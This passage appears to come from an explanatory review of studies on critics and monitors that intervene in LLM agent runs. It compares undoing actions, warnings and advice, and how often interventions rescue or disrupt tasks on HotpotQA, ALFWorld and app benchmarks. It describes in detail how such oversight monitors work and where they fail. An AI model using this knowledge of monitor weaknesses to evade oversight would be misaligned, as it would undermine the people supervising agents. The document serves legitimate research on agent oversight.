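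Warning Qwen-3-8B produced the largest gain on ALFWorld, 2.8 points, or about six of the 202 tasks. This is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. The paper's text reports no losses on ALFWorld, but the table contains three small ones. The text also reports a 4.7-point gain from undoing actions in the full evaluation, but the table shows a gain of at most 2.1 points.

### How correct answers were lost

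According to Vasudev and colleagues, whenever an intervention turned a success on HotpotQA into a failure, it came in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered "Gweilo" at once. After three interventions, it gave the term in Chinese characters, which did not match the expected answer.

In another run, the agent had correctly identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic's first intervention prompted a search, which triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Saving the agent's first answer might therefore have prevented some of the loss.

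The paper attributes MiniMax's losses partly to the number of interventions. With calibrated estimates, the critic intervened 2.7 times per task for MiniMax and 0.7 times for GLM. But with raw estimates, it intervened 2.8 times for MiniMax and 2.5 times for GLM, and GLM still lost no more than three points on HotpotQA. So how an agent responds to corrections seems to matter more than how many it receives. OS-Oracle's small gains with UI-TARS had already suggested that some agents make poor use of criticism.

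The critic's timing was also little better than random. With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, undoing actions at random steps, as often as the critic would have, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic and 53% for the critic used only after the fifth step. The agent alone achieved 57%. Retraining the critic on a 14-billion-parameter model did not improve its predictions, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task.

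The paper's recovery and disruption rates for individual agents are less reliable than its success rates. It reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotpotQA and GAIA combined. GLM's success rate should therefore have risen, but it never did on either benchmark.

The recovery and disruption rates also include ordinary variation between runs. One Qwen-3-8B run solved 57% of the HotpotQA questions, and choosing the better of two runs for each question would have solved 68%. This means that only the first run solved about 11% of all questions, and only the second solved about another 11%. A second run with no critic would therefore appear to recover a quarter of the failures and disrupt a fifth of the successes, so a pilot should also compare two unassisted runs.

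### Better advice and better timing

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tried interventions at every step except the last, not just at the steps where a critic would trigger one. They took 1,864 recorded runs by two newer agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on simulated apps, household chores and shopping. They replayed each run up to a given step, added one of four kinds of advice and let the agent continue, which produced about 82,000 new endings.

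The results confirm that advice can disrupt a run that would otherwise have succeeded. On the app tasks, advice at a random step lowered the success rate of such runs by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

They also found that the best moment to intervene often differs from the moment of the mistake. In app runs that Gemma could still rescue, the first step a judge marked wrong was usually in the last third of the run, while advice helped most in the middle. Advice also helped less after a step judged wrong than after one judged right. More accurate step labels would not solve this problem.

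The team's own monitor, VoS, learns from the recorded endings how much advice would help at each step. It also has a target of between 5% and 30% for the share of successful runs it may disturb. In live use, VoS adds advice without undoing anything. It raised benchmark scores by about seven points on average, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for Qwen on the app tasks to 18.6 for Qwen on ALFWorld.

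Qwen already succeeded on 52.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, so an agent does not have to fail almost every time for advice to help. VoS's advice includes a diagnosis of the problem and a next action, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' standard warning only prompts the agent to reconsider. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that specific feedback worked better, reducing needless blocks from 9.4% to 2.9%. But detailed feedback does not always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the warning with an explanation tailored to the task, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

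Agents sometimes correct their own errors without advice. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded desktop and web runs and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically in two steps on desktops and three on websites. They did not test any interventions, so the study doesn't show whether waiting for the agent to correct itself leads to better results. Waiting is also riskier after a wrong payment than after a click on the wrong page.

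### Interventions without an undo

Software could easily restore the earlier state in these experiments, because ALFWorld is a simulation and HotpotQA agents mostly search and answer. Once a live shop has sent a refund, the step can't be undone and a warning is the only option. On HotpotQA, every agent's success rate was two to five percentage points lower with warnings than with undoing. One possible reason is that the mistake stays in the agent's history after a warning, and *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that failed steps left in the history make later success less likely.

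Vasudev and colleagues recommend choosing between two complete runs when disruptions are more common than recoveries. On HotpotQA, a perfect choice between two runs would gain 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail. But this method doesn't suit tasks with permanent actions, because each run would repeat them.

These experiments did not test choosing among unexecuted candidates, a different intervention in which the agent never reads a rejection and its history contains only the action that ran. This may be why SWE-Verifier could raise success rates by replacing a few commands from agents that already solved most tasks. A selector can still replace a good action with a bad one, so the formula applies, but a developer would have to measure the selector's recovery and disruption rates separately. Feedback before execution can also help.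 In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), agents that learned of likely errors before acting usually made more progress than agents without feedback.

The formula also gives every failure the same weight, which is misleading when some failures do permanent damage. In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, the critic recovered seven of Qwen-3-8B's failures and disrupted 11 successes. If preventing a failure were worth more than 1.6 times as much as keeping a success, the critic would have been worth using despite the net loss of four questions.

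A critic can also be useful without helping the agent complete more tasks. Suppose an agent is about to refund the wrong customer, and a critic keeps stopping it until it gives up. The task fails with or without the critic, so the formula shows no benefit from the critic, even though it prevented the shop from losing money.

Even the pilot requires an environment that can be reset, because each task has to start from the same state with and without the critic. For an agent that issues real refunds, a developer would have to run the pilot on a test copy of the shop, where a disrupted task does no harm, and set L separately.
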